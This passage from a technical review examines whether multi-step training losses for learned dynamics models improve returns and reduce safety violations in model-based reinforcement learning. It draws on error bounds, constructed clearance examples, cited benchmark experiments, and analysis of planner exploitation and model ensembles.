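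The average distance at $k$ steps is at most $\sqrt{E_k}$, so the average cost error is at most $L\sum_k \gamma^k\sqrt{E_k}$. Lowering $E_k$ at any horizon lowers this bound, which is the most direct support for the claim that more accurate long-horizon predictions give more accurate cost estimates.

The same inequality holds for a policy that reacts to the state, provided that the policy generates both the real and the predicted path. $E_k$ doesn't measure the distance between those paths, because it is computed with the same recorded actions in reality and in the model. Once the predicted state has drifted, the policy may choose different actions in the model than in reality.

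When costs are smooth, the one-step error alone can also be used to bound the cost error. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) derives such a bound for rewards, extending the analysis in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The bound multiplies the largest one-step error by a coefficient that accounts for compounding. It requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi) < 1$, where $L_f$ limits how strongly the next state responds to changes in the current state and action, and $L_\pi$ limits how strongly the action responds to the state. Without this condition, small differences could grow faster than discounting shrinks them.

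The multi-step bound can be much tighter than the one-step bound, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the cost rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the last 20 centimetres before a hazard, so that $L = 5$ per metre. Suppose also that each prediction adds at most 1 centimetre of new error and that old error carries over unchanged. For fixed actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, the one-step bound is 495, nearly five times the largest possible total discounted cost. If tests show that the forecast is never off by more than 10 centimetres, because many of the errors cancel, the multi-step bound is 49.5.

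Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proves a multi-step bound that does not require smoothness. It uses the difference between the true and predicted distributions at each step ahead instead of the distance between states. He shows that this bound is never looser than the corresponding one-step bound when the environment is deterministic and the policy ignores the state. The one-step bound assumes the worst possible loss after any wrong transition, while the multi-step bound accounts for later predictions that become accurate again.

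His example is a simple shooting game in which a spaceship fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving. The model with the lowest possible one-step error soon produces images unlike any it was trained on. Its errors then spread until the targets disappear, usually within a few steps. Another model makes the same one-step errors on real images but still gives reasonable predictions when given one of its own flawed images, so it is useful for planning and the first model is not.

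### Hazards with a hard edge

Neither multi-step bound works well for the robot among hazards. The cost in PointGoal1 jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, so no finite $L$ exists. If the robot is 1 millimetre inside a hazard and the model places it 1 millimetre outside, the 2-millimetre error makes the predicted cost 0 instead of 1. Talvitie's bound allows for jumps in cost, but it depends on the difference between distributions, which is again at its maximum whenever two deterministic predictions differ at all.

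Squared error can still give a bound, but only if the robot keeps some clearance. A forecast that places the robot a distance $m$ outside the nearest hazard can miss a collision only if the predicted position is off by at least $m$. By Markov's inequality, the share of such forecasts with an error that large is at most $E_k/m^2$, where $E_k$ is their average squared position error. If the root-mean-square error is 10 centimetres and the clearance is 20 centimetres, at most a quarter of these forecasts can miss a collision.

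### An upper bound does not rank models

The model with the smaller upper bound on cost error may still have the larger error, because an upper bound only limits how large the error can be. For example, a model with a bound of 80 may have an error of 2, while one with a bound of 40 has an error of 35.

Timor and colleagues compared their bound with the actual difference in return in 525 test cases, each with known dynamics and a deliberately perturbed model. The bound held in every case. The median ratio of the bound to the actual difference was about 29 in 375 linear control problems and about 286 in 150 synthetic environments, but in a few cases the two were almost equal. Because the ratio varies so much, halving the bound is weak evidence that the actual difference has fallen.

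The bound can still provide a guarantee when it is small enough. Some methods add such a bound to the predicted cost, as in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021). Others tighten the constraint by the bound instead, as in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Sign, place and dimension

Squaring an error removes its sign, which matters for safety. In the exact formula for the cost error, $\delta$ is positive when the real environment leads to costlier states than the model predicts (an optimistic error) and negative when it leads to less costly ones (a pessimistic error). Errors of opposite sign can cancel. Tangri and Calliess note that a simulator's error uses up the room below the cost limit only when the simulator is optimistic, and they built the simulators in their experiments to be optimistic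 for this reason. The direction of a position error doesn't determine the sign of the cost error. If the model places the robot 10 centimetres to the left of its true position, the forecast is optimistic about a hazard on the right and pessimistic about one on the left.

Where an error occurs matters because the cost changes only at the edge of a hazard. Suppose two models each make 100 forecasts of a robot's position. Model 1 is off by 30 centimetres in ten of them, all in open space a metre from any hazard. Model 2 is off by 5 centimetres in ten of them, each time placing the robot 2 centimetres outside a hazard when it is 3 centimetres inside. All their other forecasts are exact. Model 2's average squared error is 36 times lower, but it misses ten steps of cost, while model 1 misses none. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour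 and Mohri, 2026) makes a similar point about rewards: a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. A multi-step loss doesn't solve this problem because it gives more weight to errors that grow over a rollout, which aren't necessarily the errors near a hazard.

When the outcome is random, a forecast with low squared error can also be in the wrong place. Suppose a person is about to step 30 centimetres to the left or to the right, with equal probability. A model that always predicts the midpoint has an average squared error of 0.09 square metres, even though the person never ends up there. A model that picks left or right at random, with the correct probabilities, has twice that error, 0.18 square metres.

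Finally, $E_k$ omits which parts of the state the model gets wrong. The robot in Younger's experiments receives 60 readings, and only the 16 from one lidar concern hazards. If every reading contributed equally to the squared error, the hazard lidar would account for 27% of it, as much as the lidar for the harmless vase. Better forecasts of the vase would lower $E_k$ without improving the predicted cost. The motion readings are harder to classify, since an error in speed now becomes an error in distance to a hazard later. Dann and colleagues give the extreme example of a television showing static in the background. A model that ignores the static does badly on prediction loss but can predict the value of every policy perfectly.

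### A constructed example with clearance

The effect of sign and clearance is easy to calculate in a simple example, constructed here for illustration. Define the clearance error as predicted clearance minus true clearance, in metres, so that a positive error is optimistic. Let this error be normally distributed with mean $b$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The planner keeps a predicted clearance of exactly $m$, so the robot enters the hazard when the error exceeds $m$. This happens with probability

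$$P(\text{violation}) = 1-\Phi\Big(\frac{m-b}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The mean squared error is $b^2+\sigma^2$ and doesn't depend on $m$.

| Model | $b$ | $\sigma$ | $m$ | Mean squared error | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unbiased | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 10.6% |
| B: optimistic | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 15.9% |
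| C: pessimistic | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.003% |
| D: unbiased, less spread | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.6% |
| A without clearance | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 50% |
| D without clearance | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 50% |

Model B has a lower squared error than model A but a higher violation probability. The bound from Markov's inequality is nevertheless higher for A (64%) than for B (52%). Model C has the same squared error as B but almost never violates the constraint, because its true clearance averages 0.8 metres. However, planning with C produces longer routes, and no route where hazards are close together.

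Whether model A or model B is safer depends on the clearance $m$. At $m = 0.8$, model A's violation probability is 2.3% and model B's is 0.6%. The two are equal at $m = 0.6$. So even knowing both error distributions completely wouldn't give a ranking that holds for every planner.

Greater accuracy helps when the bias stays the same and the clearance exceeds it. Going from model A to model D halves the spread and cuts the violation probability from 10.6% to 0.6%. Without clearance, the same improvement has no effect for an unbiased model, because its errors are optimistic half the time and any optimistic error, however small, puts the robot in the hazard.

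If the optimistic bias is larger than the clearance, reducing the spread makes violations more likely. With $b = 0.3$ and no clearance, halving $\sigma$ from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the squared error from 0.25 to 0.13 but raises the violation probability from 77% to 93%. With the wider spread, more of the forecasts were pessimistic, which kept the robot out of the hazard by accident. The example holds $b$ fixed, but a planner that selects among many plans tends to favour those with more optimistic errors.

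## Multi-step training and returns on control benchmarks

Experiments that vary the loss horizon usually measure return, the total reward an agent earns in an episode, on tasks without safety constraints. In the best-controlled of these experiments, loss horizons of three to five steps gave the highest returns. Longer horizons further reduced prediction error, but returns stopped rising and on some tasks fell.

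### One planner for every model

*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) compared dynamics models by giving each one to the same planner. The comparison used five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated physics problems: swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, catching a ball in a cup, making a two-legged walker walk and making a humanoid stand. The training data for each task came from a model-free agent at five stages of its training, so they ranged from random movement to skilled behaviour. The 500 episodes of data amount to about one hour for the cart-pole and five hours for the humanoid.

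Lutter and colleagues planned using model predictive control with the cross-entropy method. They tuned the planner's settings on the true simulator and kept them fixed for every learned model, so differences in reward come from the models. But settings chosen for a perfect model, such as a long planning horizon, may not suit a flawed one. They scaled rewards so that a perfect episode scores 1,000, measured squared error on half-second forecasts of held-out recordings, and averaged results over five random seeds.

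None of the learned models could control the humanoid, so the useful comparisons come from the other four tasks:

| Task | Planning horizon | Loss horizon chosen by tuning | Gain over the one-step loss | Time step that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1.25 s (125 steps) | 20 | Small | 1/100 s |
| Finger | 0.25 s (25 steps) | 5 | Large | 1/100 s |
| Ball in cup | 0.75 s (19 steps) | 3 | Large | 1/20 to 1/25 s |
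| Walker | 0.50 s (50 steps) | 5 | Small | 1/40 to 1/100 s |

Lutter and colleagues report that loss horizons of 3 to 5 steps worked best on every task, although they used 20 for the cart-pole after tuning, probably because its reward hardly depends on the loss horizon. Loss horizons of up to 10 steps still gave higher rewards than the one-step loss. With much longer loss horizons, rewards fell on the finger and ball-in-cup tasks, even though the half-second forecasts kept getting more accurate.

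These are also the two tasks on which the multi-step loss helped most. Both involve collisions between two moving bodies, where a small error in position can change whether the model predicts a contact. The choice of loss made little difference on the walker and the cart-pole.

### Gradual schedules and coarser time steps

Lutter and colleagues found that lengthening the loss horizon during training earned no more reward than using the full horizon throughout, and sometimes earned less. They started with the one-step loss and lengthened the horizon linearly, to test whether long rollouts might be too hard to learn from at the start. On the finger task, a schedule that ended at five steps earned about as much reward as the one-step loss, so it lost the whole benefit of multi-step training. They suspect that the model overfits to one-step prediction early on and never recovers.

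They also varied the time step, the amount of simulated time that one prediction covers. The planner solved the ball-in-cup task only with a coarse time step of 1/20 to 1/25 of a second. A time step of 1/50 of a second gave about a tenth of the forecast error but a much lower reward. Their explanation is that the planner doesn't need an accurate path for the ball after a collision, as long as the model doesn't predict that the ball will pass through the cup.

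The coarse model also covers the 0.75-second planning horizon in 19 predictions, compared with 38 at steps of 1/50 of a second. This may have helped the planner in ways that forecast error doesn't capture, so the experiment doesn't prove that the extra error was harmless. It does show that choosing the model with the lower error would have been a mistake.

Forecast error was still a useful measure of progress within a training run. As Lutter and colleagues trained a model for longer, its error fell and its reward rose. But the error was unreliable for choosing between finished models.

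### Policies learned inside the model

An agent can also use a model to train a policy, and here the returns are less clear. Benechehab and colleagues tested this in 2023 on the cart-pole task. They trained models with loss horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 10, giving exponentially less weight to more distant predictions. They then used each model's rollouts to train a soft actor-critic agent, a standard model-free learner, and ran the finished agent in the real simulator. The returns below are averages over three random seeds, with 90% confidence intervals:

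| Training data | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained policy | 813 ± 20 | 813 ± 32 | 832 ± 36 | 842 ± 36 |
| Expert policy | 807 ± 57 | 831 ± 44 | 822 ± 57 | 730 ± 148 |
| Expert policy, noisy sensors | 580 ± 57 | 539 ± 76 | 639 ± 23 | 558 ± 141 |
| Random actions | 309 ± 20 | 215 ± 71 | 179 ± 29 | 208 ± 42 |

Benechehab and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements are not statistically significant. The largest relative difference in the table favours the one-step loss and occurs with random data, where its interval lies entirely above the other three. They explain that an agent trained on random data stays near its starting position and does not need long-range accuracy. That would explain why multi-step training brings no gain, but not why it scores about 100 points lower. With only three seeds, the drop may not be reliable.

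Benechehab and colleagues found that, on the half-trained policy's data, models with more accurate forecasts also gave higher returns, whether accuracy was measured at 1 step or at 50. They found no clear relationship on another dataset, with noisy sensors. They also ran the full learning loop, in which the agent alternates between collecting data, updating the model and updating the policy. The loss horizon made no significant difference to the agent's returns in that loop.

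In a February 2024 preprint, Benechehab and colleagues tested accuracy much more broadly, using eight datasets from the cart-pole, a swimming robot and a running robot called the half-cheetah. They added sensor noise of up to 5% of each variable's range and measured accuracy as the share of variance the model explained, averaged over forecasts of 1 to 50 steps. Multi-step training clearly improved accuracy on seven of the eight datasets when the data were noisy.

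They measured return on only one of those datasets, which came from training an unstable cart-pole agent. They chose it because its episodes had a wide range of returns, which gave a model some chance of supporting a successful policy. The new agent trained on rollouts of 100 steps and planned 20 steps ahead when it acted. They gave it the true reward function so that errors in a learned reward could not affect the comparison.

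Without noise, the one-step model reached a return of nearly 700. Models trained with loss horizons of 2 and 4 did slightly better, but the model trained with a horizon of 10 did not, even though its forecasts were more accurate. With 1% noise, returns fell sharply for every model, and the multi-step models chosen for their accuracy did no better than the one-step model. Choosing the weights of the 10-step loss by return instead of accuracy raised the return slightly.

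The preprint concluded that multi-step models would have an advantage in noisy environments. The August 2024 conference version, *A Study of the Weighted Multi-step Loss Impact on the Predictive Error* (Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues), describes the small effect on return as surprising and reports no improvement under noise. The later conclusion fits the experiment better.

The 10-step models were also trained mainly to predict the first two or three steps. In the 2023 experiments, each step in the 10-step loss had 0.3 times the weight of the step before, which put 91% of the weight on the first two steps. In 2024, the most accurate 10-step models for noiseless data used an average factor of 0.46, which put 90% of the weight on the first three. These results are therefore weak evidence about a loss that gives substantial weight to the tenth step.

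Benechehab and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers benefited only from short loss horizons because they weighted every step equally. Their results don't support this. At a loss horizon of 10, equal weights gave a higher return than the weights they had tuned for accuracy, though both gave a lower return than the one-step baseline.

### Objective mismatch

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the underlying problem. The model is trained to assign high likelihood to the recorded transitions, while the planner chooses actions that lead to high reward. Because the training loss doesn't include reward, it gives the same penalty to an error that ruins a plan and an equally large error that has no effect on it.

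"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compares the one-step likelihood of 1,000 cart-pole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models with the reward a planner earned using each model, averaged over 10 trials. Likelihood and reward tended to rise together when the test data came from expert behaviour. The relationship was weaker on broader data, and there was no clear trend on data that covered the whole state space. A long-horizon error such as $E_k$ depends on the test data in the same way.

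Lambert and colleagues trained 50 cart-pole models of each type on data covering the whole state space and tested them with the planner as training went on. Rewards for the probabilistic models peaked and then declined while the validation loss was still improving. Lutter and colleagues, by contrast, found that reward and accuracy improved together during training.

Lambert and colleagues then searched for changes to a model that would reduce the planner's reward without reducing the model's likelihood. They started with a trained cart-pole model, with which the planner earned a reward of 176, and altered only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters. The new model had a slightly higher likelihood than the original, but the planner's reward averaged 98 over five trials. The planned actions looked much the same for both models, apart from a brief difference around step 25.

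Because the experiment deliberately searched for a harmful model, it shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them. It also used one-step likelihood, and a multi-step loss might have exposed the change. Lutter and colleagues' results are important here because ranking models by multi-step error also gave the wrong order, and nobody had altered those models to make them fail.

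Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions close to an expert trajectory. This raised the reward when training data were scarce, but made results more variable when data were plentiful. Rewards also declined when all the training data lay too close to the expert trajectory, because the model couldn't predict what would happen if the agent strayed from it. The method is less useful in practice because someone who already knows the best trajectory has less need for a planner.

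### Cases where returns improved

The strongest evidence that multi-step training can raise returns remains Lutter and colleagues' comparison on the finger and ball-in-cup tasks, which varied only the loss horizon. They also compared deterministic ensembles trained on the multi-step loss with probabilistic ensembles trained on one-step likelihood. On the walker and ball-in-cup tasks, when the planner replanned less often, the agent kept its reward with the deterministic models but lost much of it with the probabilistic ones. This is consistent with multi-step training improving the later parts of a plan, which matter more when the agent follows the plan for longer.

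The deterministic models also transferred better to new tasks. After training on walking data, they achieved an average reward of 504 on a running task, compared with 301 for the probabilistic models and 590 for the true simulator. However, the two kinds of model also differed in network size, time step and the amount of noise added to their inputs, so the loss may not be the only reason for the difference.

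Earlier results are mixed. In their 2023 review of related methods, Benechehab and colleagues describe Talvitie's hallucinated replay, which trains a model on its own outputs. It produced models with worse one-step accuracy but higher returns in some cases. Their 2024 preprint cites the 2018 paper that introduced the SLBO algorithm as another that found benefits only at short loss horizons. It also cites Byravan and colleagues (2021), who successfully used a loss horizon of 10 in model predictive control, but as a fixed design choice. Lutter and colleagues list approaches that have used multi-step training to learn better models, including Data as Demonstrator, which adds predicted states to the training inputs, and PlaNet, an agent that plans in a learned latent space.

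The book *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a larger improvement from a different method. It compares DWM, a world model built for long simulations, with one-step dynamics models on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Agents using DWM performed 44% better than those using one-step models. With the one-step models, performance on most tasks was best when policy training simulated only one or two steps, and it dropped as the simulation lengthened to five. Because the comparison replaces the whole model instead of changing its loss horizon, it is stronger evidence for long-range prediction in general than for the loss $L_h$.

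*Robotic World Model* reports the most striking practical success, using a multi-step-trained model that Singh later rebuilt. Its policies learned from simulated rollouts of more than 100 steps, then controlled a real four-legged robot and a real humanoid without further training. The paper describes these rollouts as far longer than those earlier agents such as Dreamer and TD-MPC could use. Policy learners can exploit a model's errors, so successful training over such long rollouts is good evidence that the model was accurate enough where the policies relied on it.

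It is less clear how much the multi-step loss contributed to this success, because the model also has a memory of past observations and learns to predict ground contacts as an additional target. Either feature could improve the policy without any change in the loss horizon.

*Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) also trains a robot model on its own rollouts, but the model generates video and is rewarded for visual fidelity. Clearer video may help a planner, but visual fidelity is still a measure of prediction, so, like squared error, it may improve without improving control.

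### Why lower error may not raise returns

In principle, a longer loss horizon adds no information about fully observed dynamics. Wei and colleagues note that, from a Bayesian point of view, one-step transitions already contain all the information in the data about the model. To use this information perfectly, an agent would have to track all its uncertainty about the model, which is rarely feasible. In practice it uses a few imperfect models, and the loss affects which errors those models make. A longer loss horizon might lead to errors that are smaller on average but worse for planning, for several possible reasons.

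Multi-step losses can be harder to optimise. Suppose the true value of $\theta$ in the one-parameter model $\hat s_{t+1} = \theta s_t$ is 0.78. A model with $\theta = -0.78$ makes wrong one-step predictions but perfect two-step predictions, because squaring removes the sign. If the one-step error has less than about 23% of the weight in a two-step loss, the loss has a false minimum at a negative $\theta$, where training can get stuck. Benechehab and colleagues warn about such extra solutions and suggest that poor optimisation or limited network capacity may explain their weaker results on one half-cheetah dataset.

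Training on long rollouts can also produce unstable gradients. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) compared losses on 18 dynamical systems, using the same model and starting parameters. In rollout training, the usual Gaussian likelihood could produce gradients orders of magnitude larger than a score that penalises large errors less severely. Training with that score remained numerically stable on every system.

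Optimisation problems are a poor explanation for Lutter and colleagues' results. Such problems could explain why a model fails to achieve a lower error, but these models did achieve a lower error and earned less reward. If the main difficulty was learning from long rollouts at the start, a gradual schedule should also have helped, but it didn't.

Another possibility is that the model uses its limited capacity to predict details that don't matter for the task. In the ball-in-cup task, small differences before a collision can become large afterwards. Training with a long loss horizon then strongly favors fitting the ball's path after it bounces away, even though that path is of little use for planning a catch. The success of the coarse time step fits this explanation, as does the benefit Lambert and colleagues found from concentrating on relevant transitions.

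If limited capacity were the cause, larger networks should reduce the problem. Lutter and colleagues found no consistent effect of network settings across their tasks, which is weak evidence against this explanation. A more direct test would be to train a larger network with a long loss horizon and check whether the reward recovers.

Reduced short-range accuracy would better explain why three to five steps worked best. In 2023 experiments with a two-step loss, Benechehab and colleagues found that shifting weight from the first step to the second made short forecasts worse and long forecasts better. Li and colleagues' humanoid model showed the same trade-off after training on 100-step rollouts. Lutter and colleagues' planner depended heavily on early predictions because it revised its plan up to 100 times a second. Their half-second forecasts could have become more accurate overall while those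 early predictions got worse.

This is still a conjecture. On data from the half-trained policy, the models with the best long forecasts also had the best one-step forecasts and the highest returns, so the trade-off doesn't always appear. Testing it would require an experiment that reports return and the error at each step ahead for every loss horizon.

Objective mismatch is compatible with all of these explanations but too general to replace them. It implies that error and reward can diverge, but not that they should diverge after 5 steps rather than 50. Wei and colleagues also cite evidence that performance gains shrink as accuracy improves. That could explain why rewards level off at longer loss horizons, but not why they fall.

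### From returns to violations

None of these experiments counted safety violations, and many violations can occur without a noticeable change in return. In the cart-pole task, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step earns at most 1 point, so Benechehab and colleagues' narrowest confidence interval, ±20 points, equals the maximum reward from 20 steps. An experiment that measured only return, with similar precision, could easily fail to detect that a robot spent 20 steps of every episode inside a hazard.

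A higher return doesn't imply a safer agent. Better forecasts might let a robot take a shorter route through a narrow gap between hazards, which would raise its reward but leave less room for error. A pessimistic model could lower both the return and the number of violations. A planner with a safety constraint would reject some of the riskier plans that a reward-only planner accepts, so the same model may lead the two planners to make different mistakes.

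These results show that lower long-horizon error doesn't guarantee lower closed-loop cost for every kind of cost. Lutter and colleagues found that longer loss horizons could lower both forecast error and reward on the finger and ball-in-cup tasks. If cost is defined as the reward an agent fails to earn at each step, it rose in those cases. A hazard cost may respond differently because it depends on only a few of the predictions.

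## How planners exploit model error, and what ensembles change

A planner compares many candidate plans and picks the one its model scores highest. A plan can score highest because it is good or because the model overestimates it, so the chosen plan's error tends to be more optimistic than the average candidate's. This is called model exploitation, and it can make even a small average error dangerous. Using an ensemble of models reduces exploitation, possibly by as much as a better training loss would. An experiment that changes both the loss and the number of models therefore can't show which change made the agent safer.

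### Why recorded data understate the error

A planner tries actions that may not appear in the recorded behaviour, and the model's predictions for those actions are partly guesswork. In Li and colleagues' humanoid model, long-horizon training helped much less on random actions than on familiar behaviour, which hints at this problem. Younger points out that a model that learns offline has no opportunity to correct such predictions.

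The error on chosen plans can be larger than the measured error even if the planner sticks to familiar actions. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that prediction error is measured on a sample of inputs, while an optimiser repeatedly selects action sequences whose outcomes the model overrates. These sequences may be rare in the data but still within it.

*Skill-JEPA* (2026) gives a bound that shows where test error stops being informative. The method plans over "skills", which are short action sequences compressed by a network. For a single prediction step, the model's average error on the planner's first candidates is at most its training error plus a penalty for the mismatch between the distributions of those candidates and the training data. The penalty is zero if the two distributions match. When the planner refines its search around the best candidates,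 as the cross-entropy method does, the distribution of candidates changes and the bound no longer applies directly.

Planning also depends on comparisons that recorded data can't test. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) notes that the training loss measures how well predictions match what happened, but a planner has to rank possible futures, most of which never happened. To test the ranking, the paper restores a simulator to the same state several times and runs a different action sequence each time.

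A reward error that is the same for every candidate plan does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. A constant error in predicted clearance does matter for a safety constraint, because the planner compares each clearance with a fixed margin. If the model overestimates every clearance by 20 centimetres, the planner accepts plans that it should reject.

Zhang, Chandra and da Silva (2026), in *What Should World Models Plan Over?*, propose measuring prediction error separately on logged trajectories and on the commands the planner selects. They warn that an agent's predictions may become unreliable under optimisation even when its success rate is high.

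### Choosing among 200 plans

A hypothetical example shows how large the selection effect can be. Suppose a planner considers 200 shortcuts that all run along the edge of a hazard, so each has a true clearance of zero. The model's clearance errors are independent across shortcuts and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The planner accepts a shortcut if its predicted clearance is at least 0.5 metres.

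Any one shortcut has a 0.6% chance of passing, but the planner needs only one, and the chance that at least one of the 200 passes is 71%. The largest of the 200 errors is on average 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.55 metres. So the most promising shortcut appears, on average, to clear the hazard by more than the required margin, although its true clearance is zero.

On the ball-in-cup task in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, the planner sampled 200 candidate plans at a time. That is few compared with the 3,072 action sequences that the smallest sampling planner in Younger's experiments draws at every step. The expected error grows slowly with the number of plans, from 0.31 metres for 10 plans to 0.77 metres for 10,000.

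The example rests on several assumptions that real planners don't satisfy:

- The errors are independent between plans. Similar plans usually have similar errors, so 200 real candidates count as fewer than 200. On the other hand, a planner that draws new candidates near the best ones can then search its way towards a larger error.
- The errors are normally distributed. Near a collision, a tiny change in position can change the whole outcome, so very large errors are probably more common than a normal distribution implies.
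- The average error is zero. Any optimistic bias adds directly to the 0.55 metres.
- All the plans have the same true clearance. If true clearances also varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the planner chose the largest predicted clearance, the expected error would fall to 0.39 metres, because some plans would look safe for the good reason that they were.

Greater accuracy helps here. If multi-step training cut the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.15 metres, the expected error of the most optimistic plan would fall to 0.41 metres, and the chance that at least one shortcut passes would fall from 71% to 8%. But the error has to fall on the plans that the planner considers. A reduction only on recorded data would leave the 71% unchanged.

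### The ball and the cup

Lutter and colleagues observed this exploitation in the comparison of dynamics models described earlier. On the ball-in-cup task, the planner often produced plans that caught the ball by passing it through the solid cup. The model predicted collisions between the ball and the cup when given a fixed sequence of actions, but the planner's search found sequences for which the model predicted that the ball would pass through. They conclude that the planner's ability to exploit errors near abrupt changes in the dynamics was a bigger problem than the modelling of contact. Cost changes abruptly at the edge of a hazard, so planners may exploit model errors there too.

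On the humanoid task, the planner found actions that made the simulated body float in mid-air. This is weaker evidence of a gap between test error and planning, because the humanoid models made obviously wrong predictions even without a planner.

Lutter and colleagues also compared the reward the planner predicted with the reward it obtained. The planner rarely overestimated the reward when it used the true simulator as its model, but it often did with learned models, and on the humanoid task it did so at almost every time step. On the other four tasks the most common difference was still zero, so exploitation seems to have been intermittent, although the finger and ball-in-cup tasks were more prone to it.

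The tuned models in these experiments were all ensembles of five networks. Lutter and colleagues conclude that ensembles alone do not prevent exploitation. They suggest including the planner in the model's training, so that the model learns to close the gap between expected and obtained reward.

Searching the model with gradients doesn't necessarily make the agent less safe. In Younger's main comparison, a gradient-based search that started from a sampled plan had fewer violations than planners that only sampled, though the difference was not significant. Without the sampled start, gradient-based search was much less safe.

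Model error can lead to accidents even when the planner does little searching. In *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), a planner that looked only one step ahead used a model with random noise on one variable, which the agent needed to tell which goal was active. The agent walked into the hazard in 35 of 240 episodes.

### Three ways to use an ensemble

The simplest use of an ensemble is to average its predictions. Lutter and colleagues roll out each plan in every network separately, then average the predicted rewards. A plan that exploits an error in one network usually scores badly in the others, which lowers its average.

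How much this helps depends on how alike the errors are. If each of $B$ models has errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}} .$$

Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the 0.2-metre error to 0.09 metres. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five reduces it only to 0.155 metres, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it only to 0.14 metres.

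Another option is to require that a plan be safe in every model. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* does this by enforcing the safety constraint on each sampled model instead of on their mean. The table applies both methods to the 200 shortcuts. To show how caution affects plans that are just safe enough, the last column gives the chance that the planner accepts a plan whose true clearance is exactly the required 0.5 metres.

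| Clearance used by the planner | Expected value for the most promising shortcut | Chance that any shortcut passes | Chance that an adequate plan passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.55 m | 71% | 50% |
| Mean of five, independent errors | 0.25 m | 0.0002% | 50% |
| Mean of five, correlation 0.5 | 0.43 m | 12% | 50% |
| Lowest of five, independent errors | 0.10 m | Under 0.0001% | 3% |
| Lowest of five, correlation 0.5 | 0.29 m | 0.6% | 17% |

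Taking the lowest of five predictions is safer than averaging them, partly because it adds clearance. If the errors are independent, the lowest prediction is on average 0.23 metres below the true value, which has an effect like widening the planner's margin by that amount. Widening the margin with a single model would also reduce violations.

In the remaining method, the planner penalises disagreement between the models by subtracting a multiple of their spread from their mean prediction. Lutter and colleagues cite MOReL and MOPO, two offline methods that lower the reward in states where the models disagree. Zhang and colleagues train two dynamics models independently and add their disagreement to the cost of each plan.

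A penalty on disagreement works badly when the models share an error. In the example, raising the correlation between the models' errors from 0 to 0.9 cuts their typical spread from 0.2 to 0.06 metres, so the penalty shrinks even though the error of their mean rises from 0.09 to 0.19 metres. Shared errors are likely when the networks learn from the same data, as Lutter and colleagues' did. Their networks differed only in their starting weights and in the order and grouping of the training examples. Disagreement still gave some warning around contacts, rising, for example, when the finger touched the object or the walker's foot touched the floor.

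A second model can also check a plan after the search has finished. If its errors are independent of the first model's, it is no more likely to overrate the chosen plan than any other, and in the example it would pass a bad shortcut only 0.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues similarly shortlist the lowest-cost plans, then use a separate predictor, not used in the search, to choose which one to execute.

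Instead of adding models, one can restrict the planner's search. *Back on Track* (2026) samples candidates close to the action that an existing policy would take. The paper claims only that this reduces exploitation, and acknowledges that the candidates must still vary enough to include a useful correction.

### Ensemble size as a confound

Lutter and colleagues measured how reward changed with the number of networks in the ensemble. For deterministic models, an ensemble doubled the reward on the ball-in-cup task and raised it by up to 20% on the other solvable tasks. Probabilistic models benefited more, with clear gains on every task except the cart-pole. Using more than five networks added little, as one would expect if the networks' errors were correlated. A single network still made progress on the tasks but reached a lower reward.

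Comparing five networks trained on a multi-step loss with a single network trained on the one-step loss would not show whether the loss or the ensemble caused any difference in results. On the ball-in-cup task, the ensemble alone could double the reward. Safety comparisons have the same problem. In the 200-shortcut example, averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 cuts the standard deviation of the error by 23%. A multi-step loss that made a single model 23% more accurate on those plans would have the same effect on violations.

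The comparison also doesn't control for computation. Training computation grows in proportion to both the number of networks and the loss horizon, so five networks with a loss horizon of 5 need about 25 times as many predictions per update as one network with the one-step loss. Lutter and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that the ensemble keeps its advantage at equal computation.

A proper test would train both a single network and an ensemble of five with each of the two losses. It would keep the planner, the safety margin and the way of combining predictions the same. Results from single networks might not carry over to ensembles, because the benefit depends on which errors the loss removes.

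In the example with a correlation of 0.5, half the variance of each model's error is shared with the other models and half is specific to that model. For a single model, halving the variance of either part lowers the expected error of the most optimistic plan from 0.55 to 0.48 metres. For the mean of five models, halving the shared part lowers it from 0.43 to 0.32 metres, but halving the individual part lowers it only to 0.41, because averaging has already removed most of that part. A multi-step loss that helps one network might therefore be almost no help with five if it mainly corrects errors specific to each network, or it might keep its full value if it mainly corrects errors that all the networks make.

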